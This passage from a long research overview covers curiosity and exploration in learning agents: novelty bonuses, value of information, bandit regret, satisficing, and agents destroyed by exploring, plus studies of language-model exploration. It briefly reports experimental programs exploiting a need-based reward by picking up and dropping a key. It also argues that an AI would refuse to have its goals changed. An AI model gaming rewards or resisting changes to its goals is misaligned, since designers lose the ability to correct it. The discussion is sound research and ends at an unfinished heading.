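Needs that grew quickly caused problems even without the button. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 DoorKey programs kept picking up the key and dropping it, because every pick-up relieved a need. This was also a bad strategy, since the other two needs stayed near their maximum. When needs grew by 1/160 per step, no program did this. In KeyCorridor, some programs picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but they all went on to solve the game.

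Metoyer tested one learning algorithm on two small games and kept nearly all of the algorithm's settings fixed. Another algorithm, or the same one with less random exploration, might have found the better strategy. The results still show that a ceiling on reward isn't enough to keep a program at its task, because the program can fail to learn that the ceiling removes the incentive to give up the task.

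### How well a refilling need explores

Metoyer also compared the need for new views with a more ordinary reward, a novelty bonus of 1/√*n* that starts over in every game. For this test the program had no other needs and no reset button. It trained on DoorKey's usual 8 × 8 grid, and Metoyer tested it there and on a 16 × 16 grid.

| Reward for exploring | Runs solved on 8 × 8, out of 20 | Runs solved on 16 × 16, out of 20 |
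|---|---|---|
| Need that grows by 1/640 per step | 11 | 6 |
| Need that grows by 1/160 per step | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty bonus | 17 | 8 |

The difference between 6 and 8 could easily be chance, but the novelty bonus also gave a clearly higher average success rate on the larger grid (0.58 against 0.33 for the slower need). The earlier success of the three needs therefore seems to have come mainly from the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which guided the program toward finishing the game. Refilling the needs did not improve results. The programs first solved the game after a median of about 312,000 steps with refilling at 1/160 and 283,000 without it.

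Limiting the pace means losing some exploration. When a need is already close to zero, the next new view brings almost no reward, even if the key is just out of sight, while a novelty bonus still gives the full reward. The complete failure of the faster need may have another cause. To make the comparison fair, Metoyer scaled each need so that a random player would receive about as much reward from it as from the novelty bonus. This multiplied the faster need's rewards by more than seven, so changes in the need could easily outweigh the single point for finishing the game.

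## Curiosity as a means, or switched off after learning

A machine with a capped or refilling need for novelty still wants novelty for its own sake. A designer could instead build a machine that wants information only to help it make decisions. This machine would lose interest in a question once no answer would change its decision, so the designer wouldn't have to guess how much novelty is enough.

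### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much an agent's expected payoff rises if it learns something before choosing. Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth either 0 or 16 with equal chance. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent choosing now takes A and gets 10. If it first learns B's value, it takes B half the time, for 16, and A the other half, for 10. That averages 13, so the information is worth 3, and the agent will give up as much as 3 to get it.

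Once the agent knows what B is worth, it gains nothing by asking again. If A were worth 16, the agent would also gain nothing by asking, because B could at best equal A.

| Worth of A | Choosing now | Average after finding out about B | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| 14 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

In every row, the agent gains exactly 1 bit by finding out about B, so an agent that seeks information for its own sake would be equally keen to find out each time. An agent that cares only about the choice is keenest to find out when A and B seem about equally good.

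Some evidence is too weak to be worth anything by itself. Suppose A is worth 10 again, and the agent can only ask an adviser who is right about B 60 percent of the time. If the adviser recommends B, B's average rises only to 9.6, so the agent takes A whatever the adviser says. But two such independent opinions are together worth about 0.28, because if both advisers recommend B, its average rises to about 11.1. An agent that judged each question separately would never ask the first adviser, so getting this benefit requires planning several questions ahead.

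### Whether a mind needs to be curious

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares of MIRI argues, against a common assumption, that an intelligent machine could learn without being curious as people are. He separates curious behavior, such as looking into a surprise until it makes sense, from the drive evolution gave people to behave this way and from the value they place on curiosity for its own sake. A machine that has to do difficult things probably needs the behavior, because it helps with understanding the world, but it won't necessarily have the drive or value discovery as people do. Similarly, a robot sent out for coffee can avoid trucks without fearing death, because it couldn't deliver the coffee after being run over.

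*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument at greater length. ("Convergent" traits are those that minds with very different goals would all end up with.) In one example, someone notices an odd patch of dirt, digs for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. A machine that calculated the value of every answer might seem bound to miss the treasure, since it had no reason to expect any.

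The reply is that a machine can learn from past cases how often pointless-looking investigations turn out to be useful. If digging takes 1 unit of effort and one odd patch in 500 hides something worth 1,000 units, a patch is worth 2 on average and the machine should dig. If only one in 2,000 does, it should walk on. It could learn to investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom but to dig up odd patches only when digging takes little effort.

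A machine that already explores when exploring is useful has no obvious reason to give itself a love of discovery. *If Anyone Builds It* compares doing so to taking a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to get into cars, but someone who took the pill might spend all day opening and closing one.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that learning systems develop curiosity only where it is useful. The world has to contain something unpredictable that the agent can learn, and the agent needs a memory, a way to use what it learns, and enough time for the benefits to make up for the effort of learning. An ideal agent might look curious under these conditions, but it would not value information for its own sake.

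Branwen also suggests that a fleet of robots could explore without any of them being curious. Each robot would commit completely to one theory of the world and act on it until it succeeded or was destroyed. The fleet would then pool the results.

### Getting started

To work out that an answer is worth 3, an agent has to know what the options are and roughly what each might be worth, and at the start of training it knows neither. For this reason, Byrnes thinks that an AI that learns from scratch, as most of the human brain does in Byrnes's view, needs an innate curiosity drive early on.

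Byrnes thinks designers can probably turn the drive off later. An AI that already understands the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell would look for new information because experience has taught it that this helps with inventions. A reader of Soares's essay makes a similar point about the early stage, arguing that a superintelligence could work out by planning when to act curious, but something has to get it to that level first.

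Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether programs could learn to explore without ever being rewarded for exploring. They fine-tuned a language model to play sets of three slot machines and to cross a grid with holes, rewarding it only for payouts or for reaching the goal. Each set of machines or grid stayed the same for a random number of rounds before a new one replaced it. In the scores below, 0 is the average for acting at random and 1 is the score of a player who already knows the best choices.

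| Average rounds before a change | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

With 30 rounds, the program outscored two standard exploration methods on the slot machines (0.61 and 0.50). When the world changed after every round, nothing the program learned would still be true in the next one, and its advantage over random play disappeared, as expected if exploring is only a means. Cutting its memory had a similar effect. On the grid, its score fell from 0.67 to about zero when it could see only the last 64 items of its history instead of 1,024. The scores measure exploration only indirectly, but the program also visited a broad range of squares early on and later kept mostly to paths towards the goal.

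Some of this exploring happened without any plan to learn from it. On the slot machines, a program trained to maximize only the current round's reward explored almost as well. Rentschler and Roberts found that its choices were close to random when it had seen little evidence and became more consistent as it saw more, so the early randomness led it to try different machines.

These experiments show that a curiosity drive isn't always necessary, but they don't refute Byrnes. The program learned from records of random play, so it never had to find the goal itself during training. Random play reaches the goal of a small grid often enough to learn from, but might never reach the exit of a large maze. The program also started as a language model, which had already learned a lot from human writing. Branwen also mentions that people have explored so much, and recorded so much of it, that an AI may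 be able to learn from their curiosity instead of having its own.

A program can therefore start learning through a drive or random play and, once trained, still stop exploring when there is nothing left to gain. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes a program trained on slot machines with linked payouts. It learned to use one play to explore, for no reward, and then to rely only on what it knew.

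### A search that tails off

Yudkowsky imagines this kind of curiosity in a machine that wanted only to make paperclips. It would start by putting a lot of resources into finding better ways to make them. As improvements became harder to find and less valuable, it would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips, always by the best method it knew. Eventually it would do the same thing over and over without getting bored.

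This machine reaches aggregate satiation. It may never have seen most of the states it could reach, but it has no use for them.

According to Yudkowsky, evolution may have given people boredom so that they would explore, but they now want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake. Beings without this desire might spend their whole history replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had found. He lists boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. A designer might welcome a tool whose desire for novelty can be satisfied, but a civilisation run by such machines could be very dull.

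One reader objected that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. That may be true, but most of them would presumably still mind playing a single level forever.

An AI whose curiosity was only a means would also lose interest in people once it could learn nothing useful from them, so xAI's original hope that a curious AI would keep humanity around wouldn't apply to it.

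### When the goal has no limit

An agent that wants an unlimited amount of something may also have an unlimited use for information about how to get it. If every figure in the example with A and B were a million times larger, the answer would be worth 3 million, and the agent would knock down many walls to learn it.

If Anyone Builds It describes an extreme case in which a superintelligence with a billion galaxies wants to eat as many cheesecakes as possible, with tastier ones counting for more. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, never the same one twice. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into its favourite cheesecake and eat that until the end of time.

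A simple model shows why the search tails off. Suppose each recipe is equally likely to have any tastiness from 0 to 1. The agent decides in advance how many recipes to try, eats one cake of each, and then eats only the best. The best of *k* recipes has an average tastiness of *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 0.5 for one recipe and 0.9 for nine. An agent that will eat *N* cakes maximizes its expected total tastiness by trying about √(2*N*) − 1 recipes.

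| Cakes to eat | Recipes to try | Share of cakes spent on trying |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19 | 9.5% |
| 20,000 | 199 | 1% |
| 2,000,000 | 1,999 | 0.1% |
| 200,000,000 | 19,999 | 0.01% |

As the number of cakes grows, the number of recipes tried also grows without limit, as the objection says, but the share of cakes used to try new recipes falls towards zero. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the search takes up less and less of what the agent does.

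The share of cakes spent on new recipes falls because no cake can be tastier than 1. If tastiness had no ceiling and the best recipe's tastiness grew as the square root of the number tried, the agent would do best to spend about a third of its cakes on new recipes, however many cakes it had. Yudkowsky's picture therefore depends on discoveries eventually being worth less and less. That seems likely for paperclips, but less obvious for a goal such as understanding mathematics.

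Making curiosity a means to a goal limits it only if the goal itself is limited. Even if curiosity takes up a tiny share of a vast project, that share can be enormous, as the first galaxy shows, though the cheesecake-eater's goal does far more damage than its curiosity. An agent that wanted only 1,000 cakes would try about 44 recipes and then have no use for a new one. It might still keep checking that it had really eaten 1,000, like the machine that counts its paperclips.

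### When the drive outlasts its reward

Byrnes's plan requires the drive to disappear when designers turn it off, but removing a reward doesn't remove what a program has learned from it. Suppose a program that receives a bonus of 1 for exploring has learned to value exploring at 1. If training continues without the bonus, and each attempt moves this value a tenth of the way towards zero, the value falls to 0.35 after ten attempts and 0.005 after fifty. If training stops when the bonus does, the value stays at 1.

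Designers would therefore have to keep training the program after removing the bonus, in situations where exploring sometimes wastes time. These situations would have to vary, because a program that learned not to explore mazes pointlessly might still open every locked cupboard in an office.

Human curiosity is a reason to take this problem seriously. People still seek novelty when it does nothing for their survival or their children, if Yudkowsky is right about where boredom came from. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that an AI might likewise develop lasting desires of its own if its designers rewarded it early on for exploring at random.

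It also suggests that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation, which wouldn't waste effort on useless puzzles. But another argument in the same article makes this seem less likely. An AI that wanted only to make titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wanted happiness, because it could foresee that the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted novelty for its own sake would refuse to become one that didn't. An AI would make the switch only if it already treated exploring as a means to its other goals, or if those goals mattered more to it than novelty.

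Designers could test for a leftover drive by letting the trained agent give up a little reward for answers that can't affect any choice it will make. An agent that wants information only as a means will refuse, unless it suspects that the answer will be useful one day. The testers would have to rule out that suspicion before concluding that an agent that accepts still has the drive.

### Settling on the wrong option

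An agent that stops exploring when exploring no longer seems worthwhile can stop too soon. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, the economist Michael Rothschild (1974) compared a shop that doesn't know what its customers will pay to a gambler playing a slot machine with two arms. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, explain that Rothschild asked whether a seller who makes the best possible use of every price is certain to learn the truth about demand eventually, and the answer is no. Trying another price usually means giving up some profit now, and Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, give this cost as the reason that learning can remain incomplete.

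Suppose a gambler can take a sure 0.5 on every play or try a machine that pays either 1 or nothing. The gambler's discount factor is 0.75, so all later plays together count for as much as three plays now. In 1979 John Gittins published a way to calculate the sure payment per play that would be exactly as good as continuing to test a machine. *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces some of the values. If the gambler has seen only one win and one loss, the machine is worth 0.62 per play, so the gambler tries it again. After one more loss it is worth 0.43, so the gambler switches to the sure 0.5.

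That decision is permanent, because taking the sure payment teaches the gambler nothing more about the machine. If the machine really pays out 80 percent of the time, there is a one-in-five chance that the next play will drive the gambler away for good. The gambler then misses out on an average of 0.3 on every later play, without having made any mistake in reasoning. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, point out that with independent options this risk never disappears as long as the agent discounts the future. An agent could learn the truth by checking every option forever at longer and longer intervals, but an impatient agent would judge the sacrifice too great.

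Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove that an agent's average loss shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more patient, whichever option is really best. The proof requires the agent's initial beliefs to be spread widely enough over the possibilities. They also construct beliefs that put a lump of probability on one possibility, under which an agent can choose the worse option forever.

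A seller can also get stuck charging a price from which it learns nothing. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the share of customers who will buy at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*. At a price of 1, half of them will buy under either formula, so the seller can't learn from sales which is right. Suppose the seller is two-thirds sure of the second formula and always charges the price with the highest expected profit on the next customer. That price is exactly 1, so neither the seller's beliefs nor the price ever changes. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses 8 percent of the possible profit if the first is right and 6 percent if the second is.

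This seller doesn't value information, and one that did might experiment with 1.1 for a while. Harrison and colleagues found two simple changes to the seller's rule that keep its total expected loss below a fixed amount, however many customers come. But Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, show that valuing information isn't always enough. Their seller can choose any price in a range, knows that demand follows a straight line, and plans ahead perfectly. Once it is fairly sure of its beliefs, a small price change costs very little, but the information gained is also worth very little. Eventually the information isn't worth the cost, and the seller stops experimenting before it has learned the slope of the line.

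In this model, under fairly general conditions, the seller will almost certainly never learn the true slope, and knows this from the start. Kaji and colleagues conclude that only infinite patience justifies complete learning. They note that the result could change if the seller also learned from a competitor's prices or other outside data. An agent with a novelty drive might do better, because it would occasionally try an unusual price even when it had no other reason to.

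### Novelty as a tie-breaker

A designer who wants to keep some of that drive could rank novelty below all of the agent's other aims. If two routes to the office are equally fast, safe and cheap, the agent takes the one it hasn't tried, but if the new route is even a second slower, it takes the old one. The agent never tires of new routes, so the drive has no limit, but it won't compromise any other aim, even slightly, to satisfy it.

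*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) describes a school of researchers who put learning first. They require a method to find the better option eventually, and only then compare how much reward methods lose along the way.

Using novelty as a tie-breaker sacrifices little reward, but it may not teach the agent much. Fudenberg and He's guarantee for patient agents holds however the agents break ties. The failure that Kaji and colleagues describe affects every optimal policy, including those that choose at random between equally good actions, so their seller wouldn't avoid it by breaking ties in favour of new prices.

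Exact ties are also rare when an agent calculates values to many decimal places. A designer could treat options as tied if they are within 0.01 of each other, but then the agent could lose up to 100 over 10,000 choices.

The safety of this design depends on how complete the other aims are. If nobody gave the agent a reason to care about a hedge, it rates leaving the hedge alone and digging it up as equally good, and chooses whichever is more novel. Once the agent has satisfied all its other aims, every option they don't rule out is equally good, so it will go on looking for new states forever.

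## How much exploration a useful agent needs

An agent that stops exploring too soon can settle permanently on the wrong option, as Rothschild's gambler may, but if it never stops, it keeps putting effort into options it has good reason to reject. For the simplest version of this problem, mathematicians know how much testing an agent needs. It can never stop completely, but its tests can become extremely rare.

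### Testing forever, but rarely

In the *bandit problem*, a player faces several slot machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out, and chooses one to play on each try. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) considered clinical trials a more worthwhile example, in which doctors choose between treatments of unknown effectiveness for one patient after another. The player's *regret* is the total reward lost by not choosing the best machine on every try. If one machine pays 1 on 60 percent of tries and another on 50 percent, each try of the worse machine adds 0.1 to the expected regret.

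Even a silly strategy does well somewhere. A player who always picks the left-hand machine has no regret if that machine happens to be the best. Lai and Robbins therefore considered only strategies that do well whatever the payout rates are, meaning that regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of the number of tries, *T*. They proved that in the long run such a strategy must test each worse machine at least about ln *T* / KL times. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how quickly a machine's results reveal that it isn't as good as the best one. If the worse machine pays out with probability *p* and the best with probability *q*, then

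KL = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, KL is about 0.0204.

| Tries | Tests of the worse machine | Regret from those tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 338 | 34 |
| 1,000,000 | 677 | 68 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,015 | 102 |

Between the millionth try and the billionth, the player tests the worse machine only 338 more times, or about once every three million tries.

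The logarithm comes from the risk of bad luck. After *n* tests, the player can't rule out that the machine is the better one. The chance that a machine with a rate of 0.6 would perform like one with a rate of 0.5 for *n* tests is very roughly e^(−*n* × KL). A player who wrongly drops a machine loses a little on every later try, so over *T* tries the chance of this mistake must be at most about 1/*T*. Setting e^(−*n* × KL) equal to 1/*T* gives *n* = ln *T* / KL. Machines with nearly equal rates need far more tests. For rates of 0.59 and 0.6, the formula gives about 66,000 tests in a million tries.

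These figures are a guide to the long run, not a forecast for any particular million tries. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) shows that regret at first grows almost in proportion to the number of tries, because the player can't yet tell the machines apart. The logarithmic formula describes only a final phase, when new tests just confirm what the player already believes. With many machines, a player may never reach that phase.

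Lai and Robbins also found a strategy that matches their lower limit. The player compares the leading machine's average with an optimistic estimate for each of the others, and goes back to any machine whose estimate is still high enough. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) credits them with introducing this idea, the upper confidence bound, which the UCB1 bonus also uses. The bonus grows again while a machine goes untested, which helps in a bandit problem because it sends the player back to a machine whose poor results may only have been bad luck.

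### A fixed number of tests

A designer might instead have the agent test each machine a set number of times and then commit to the one with the better average. With the same two machines, the results are roughly as follows.

| Tests of each machine | Chance of choosing the worse one | Expected regret over a million tries | Over a billion tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 7,700 | 7.7 million |
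| 500 | 0.07% | 120 | 70,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003% | 100 | 400 |

More tests make a mistake less likely but never impossible, and an agent can't correct a mistake once it has committed. The expected loss therefore grows in proportion to how long the agent keeps running, however small the chance of a mistake.

A designer who knows how many tries there will be and how far apart the rates are can calculate a sensible number of tests. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, call fixed numbers "hopeless" when the gap is unknown, because the right number depends on it. Their example is a company that shows visitors two versions of its website and then keeps the more profitable one for the rest of the month. The company could instead keep testing until the results look clear. But for the normally distributed rewards they study, even the best strategy of this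 kind has twice the long-run regret of one that never commits, because a version that looked better in the test may do worse later.

### When good enough will do

A player who only wants a decent machine can have a finite total of regret. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, set a target for the average payout and count a loss only when the player picks a machine that falls short of it. Their simplest method works like this:

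1. Try each machine once.
2. If any machine's average so far is at or above the target, play the one with the highest average.
3. Otherwise, pick a machine at random.

Suppose the target is 0.55 and the two machines still have rates of 0.5 and 0.6. Michel and colleagues' formula then limits the total expected shortfall to about 80, however long the player continues.

This player also makes mistakes, but playing a bad machine also tests it. If the worse machine starts with a lucky streak, the player stays with it until its average drops below 0.55, and then explores again. An agent that has committed to a machine ignores such results, so exploring first and then committing doesn't work here either, as Michel and colleagues point out.

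The finite limit is less impressive in practice than it sounds. A shortfall of 80 allows for about 1,600 plays of the worse machine, and the minimum set by Lai and Robbins doesn't pass that number until about 150 trillion tries. But 80 is a guaranteed maximum, so the actual shortfall may be smaller, and in experiments the satisficing methods did better than standard ones at reaching a target.

A satisficing player has something close to aggregate satiation. While its machine's average stays above the target, no other machine attracts it, however new, so it may never discover a third machine that pays out 90 percent of the time. The player can also resume searching very late. If a machine has paid out on 60 percent of a million tries and then breaks, it has to fail about 91,000 times in a row before its average drops below a target of 0.55.

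The target also has to be achievable. With a target of 0.7, the player would keep picking at random nearly all the time. Michel and colleagues' second method handles this by keeping an optimistic estimate for each machine. Once all these estimates are below the target, the method drops the target and looks for the best machine as UCB1 does, with regret that grows logarithmically. A designer can therefore use it without knowing whether the target is achievable, but if it isn't, the agent never stops testing the machines.

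*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) extends the finite limit to problems where the options form a continuous range, such as prices. It also proves that some loss is unavoidable and that, in one such problem, halving the distance between the target and the best possible reward can double that loss. An ambitious target can therefore require more exploration even when the agent can reach it.

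### Learning a whole world in advance

In a slot-machine problem, the player can pick any machine at any time, but an agent in a maze may have to make a dozen correct moves to test one door. A designer who wants the agent to be useful for many tasks could also let it explore the maze before giving it a task.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much exploring this takes in a finite world where the agent returns to a starting point after a fixed number of steps. Their method has four stages:

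1. Take each state in turn, pretend that reaching it is the only thing that earns a reward, and use a standard learning program to find ways of getting there.
2. Go back to all these states many times, trying different actions in each.
3. Use the records to estimate where each action leads.
4. When someone supplies a real reward, work out a plan from the estimates, without any further exploring.

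The agent can repeat the fourth stage for any number of rewards. If it must be highly accurate, the number of rounds of exploration it needs grows roughly as *S*², where *S* is the number of states in its world. For an agent that knows its reward from the start, the number grows only in proportion to *S*. In a world of 100 states, preparing for every possible task therefore takes something like a hundred times as much exploration as preparing for one.

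Some states are almost impossible to reach, and an agent that had to study them would never finish. Jin and colleagues give the example of a state that even the best plan reaches only one time in a million. Their agent ignores such states because they can hardly affect the average reward. This is reasonable when rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, as they assume, but not if the rare state is a disaster with a reward of minus one billion.

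A finite amount of exploring is enough here because Jin and colleagues ask only for plans within a chosen distance of the best. If that distance is 0.01 per round, the agent may lose up to 10,000 in reward over a million rounds without detecting the loss. Their guarantee also has a small chance of failing, and it holds only if the world doesn't change after the exploring ends. Within those limits, the agent needs no lasting desire for novelty, because it can start work once it has visited a list of places often enough.

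### Worlds where exploring can kill

So far a wrong choice has lost the agent only a little reward. Much of reinforcement learning similarly assumes *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption and finds that meeting even a very modest standard of success then becomes dangerous.

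The standard is *asymptotic optimality*. An agent meets it if, in any world that a computer program could generate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is by then. This is a weak standard, since an agent stuck in a pit counts as optimal once it makes the best of the pit. The theorem also assumes that, in the real world, nothing the agent can do will keep its reward close to the maximum forever, though it may occasionally receive the maximum. This assumption is called No Heaven.

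Under these conditions, Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event at all, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because in the real world an agent that can't find any way to come to harm has usually lost the power to do much else. (A chess program that can't harm itself isn't incapacitated in this sense.)

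The proof depends on showing that the agent has to try everything, over and over. Suppose an agent has jumped off a roof three times and decides never to do it again:

1. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which a fourth jump brings the maximum reward forever.
2. An agent that never jumps again would fall short of the best possible result in that world for the rest of its life.
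3. An asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in every such world, so it must jump a fourth time. The same argument then applies to a fifth jump, and to every later one.
4. If each jump has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving them all is zero.

If each jump carries a one in a thousand risk of death, an agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand jumps and about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving ten thousand. The No Heaven assumption matters in the second step because an agent that already had the maximum reward forever would lose nothing by refusing to jump.

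As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

Exploration can kill an agent even if the agent has only a finite amount to learn and its curiosity fades. The agent can gain a finite total of information from infinitely many explorations, and an exploration that teaches it almost nothing can still be fatal. The theorem covers two agents of this kind, BayesExp and Inq. Inq is the agent from Cohen and colleagues' earlier paper whose chance of exploring approaches zero.

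The theorem gives no timescale for this. Suppose an agent explores at step *t* with a chance of 1/*t*, and each exploration has a 1 percent chance of destroying it. It is certain to be destroyed eventually, but it has about a 75 percent chance of surviving the first trillion steps. If its chance of exploring were 1/*t*² instead, it would explore fewer than two times on average and have a 98 percent chance of surviving forever. However, it wouldn't be guaranteed to become optimal in every world.

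One solution is to give up the guarantee, as AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-seeker, does. AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. In an example from the paper, one button always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing until some unknown moment, after which it gives 1 forever. There is an even chance that this moment never comes. At the start, the second button is worth pressing once. But if the agent presses it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103, and the agent does better not to press it again. Cohen and colleagues consider this behavior reasonable, given their theorem.

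### Leaving exploration to a mentor

They also designed an agent, called Mentee, that can keep learning without taking these risks itself. It never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough, it lets a mentor choose the action and watches what happens. Otherwise, it does whatever it expects to bring the most reward.

Mentee has a finite amount to learn about the world and about how the mentor behaves. If its chance of asking for help stayed above some fixed level, it would keep gaining information at a steady rate and eventually exceed that amount, which is impossible, so the chance must approach zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It can do better because it copies the mentor only while exploring.

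Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap could not get out and lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked for help on about 7 percent of steps and scored higher on average than its mentor. It also outscored Inq, BayesExp and a third asymptotically optimal agent, all of which explored until they fell into traps.

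This shows that a useful agent can learn from a fairly incompetent mentor, as long as the mentor is careful. Someone still has to find that mentor, and a person who is safe in familiar surroundings may not recognise the dangers of new ones. The guarantee also covers only Mentee's exploring, which is as safe as the mentor. Its other actions could still lead it into a trap where it wrongly expected a reward. And although Mentee asks the mentor for help less and less often, the proof doesn't show that it will ever stop asking.

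Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that mistakes do no lasting harm, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not a broken neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

### Novelty that fades too soon

Programs that play video games can't be destroyed, since the game starts again, and their designers have had more trouble with too little exploration than with too much. A fading novelty bonus can make a program abandon a promising area before fully exploring it. For example, a program might start between two mazes, explore half of the left-hand one, collecting bonuses as it goes, and then happen to wander into the right-hand one. By the time it finishes there, the bonuses in the explored half of the left-hand maze have faded. The unexplored half would still earn it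 full bonuses, but the program learns the value of a path from rewards it has received, and the path back no longer offers any. The researchers who built Go-Explore, a program from 2019, called this problem *detachment*. They addressed it by keeping a list of promising places and sending the program back to them.

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind published a different solution, a program called Never Give Up, which measures novelty in two ways. The first measure compares what the program sees with what it has already seen in the current game, and resets with every new game. The second covers the program's whole training and fades permanently as things become familiar. The program multiplies the first by a number between 1 and 5 that depends on the second. A room it has never seen before can therefore earn up to five times the usual bonus, but a room familiar from earlier games still earns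 the usual bonus when the program first enters it in a new game.

Suppose a game has 100 rooms and the program visits each one once per game. Under an ordinary bonus of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of visits to a room across all games, each room earns the program only 0.01 in the ten-thousandth game, for a total of 1. If the bonus instead resets to 1 at the start of each game, the program still earns 100 in that game and in every later one, so it is always rewarded for going through the familiar rooms to whatever lies beyond them. Never Give Up, which uses a bonus that resets each game, averaged 8,400 points in the Atari game *Pitfall!*, where earlier programs had scored nothing without human demonstrations or hand-made aids.

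The total novelty reward from this method has no limit, even in a finite game. Its designers could accept that because they also trained the program to play with different weights on novelty, including zero, so what it learned by exploring could help it play simply to win. In Metoyer's small experiment, a novelty bonus that restarted with each game did better than a need that refilled, which is further evidence that renewed novelty is useful during training. Neither result is a reason to leave the drive on after training.

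### Language models that settle too quickly

Most current AI agents are built on language models, and several studies from 2026 suggest that they explore too little. In an experiment from *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model chose between two other agents, one better than the other, to handle a task in each of 50 rounds. A UCB method mostly chose the better agent and occasionally checked the other. The language models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds, and in many of the 30 runs it was the worse one. They behaved like the player who commits after a fixed number of tests, but they committed after very few.

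*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports the same rigidity when two options each gave a reward 25 percent of the time, and when one gave a reward 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. In the first task, sticking with one option doesn't reduce the expected reward, though the model has no way to verify this. Making the models' output more random made their choices look more varied but didn't change their underlying strategy. This fits the theory, because random choices are useful only if the agent uses the results.

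Names can also discourage a model from exploring. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the options meaningful labels, and the models explored less and relied more on what the words suggested. The models did better when the labels matched the payouts and much worse when they didn't. Prior knowledge can replace exploration, as it did for the agent with only ten bits to learn, but only if it is correct.

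*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) found that agents knew little about their surroundings mainly because they hadn't explored them, and less because they failed to recall what they had seen. Their training is probably part of the reason they explored so little. The paper points out that developers usually train agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible, which discourages looking around.

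*Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how many of the important places, objects and possible actions in an environment an agent discovered, and found that agents trained only on tasks behaved in narrow, repetitive ways. It therefore alternated between training that rewarded completing tasks and training that rewarded discovery. The trained agent then gets a limited number of steps to explore before it starts a task. The discovery reward is bounded because the list of items to discover is fixed, and the step limit ends exploration even if some items remain undiscovered. Exploring before starting the task is a practical version of the two phases that Jin and colleagues studied, but without their guarantee.

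Developers can also add a novelty bonus directly. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, from 2025, rewards a model for final answers it has rarely given before. If the bonus were based on whole pieces of reasoning instead, a model could collect it forever by rewording the same mistake, because almost every piece of reasoning differs from the last in some detail.

Sharing discoveries also helps. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), groups of three language-model agents shared what they learned over 30 game days in a Minecraft-style world, with no assigned task. Of 30 agents, 6 obtained obsidian, which players need to reach a separate region called the Nether, and 4 reached it. No agent using the comparison methods did either. All the runs used the same map, so the result may not carry over to other worlds. But it suggests that a group can explore further without its members having a stronger drive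 for novelty, because each can build on what the others have found.

### Thirty hours on an island

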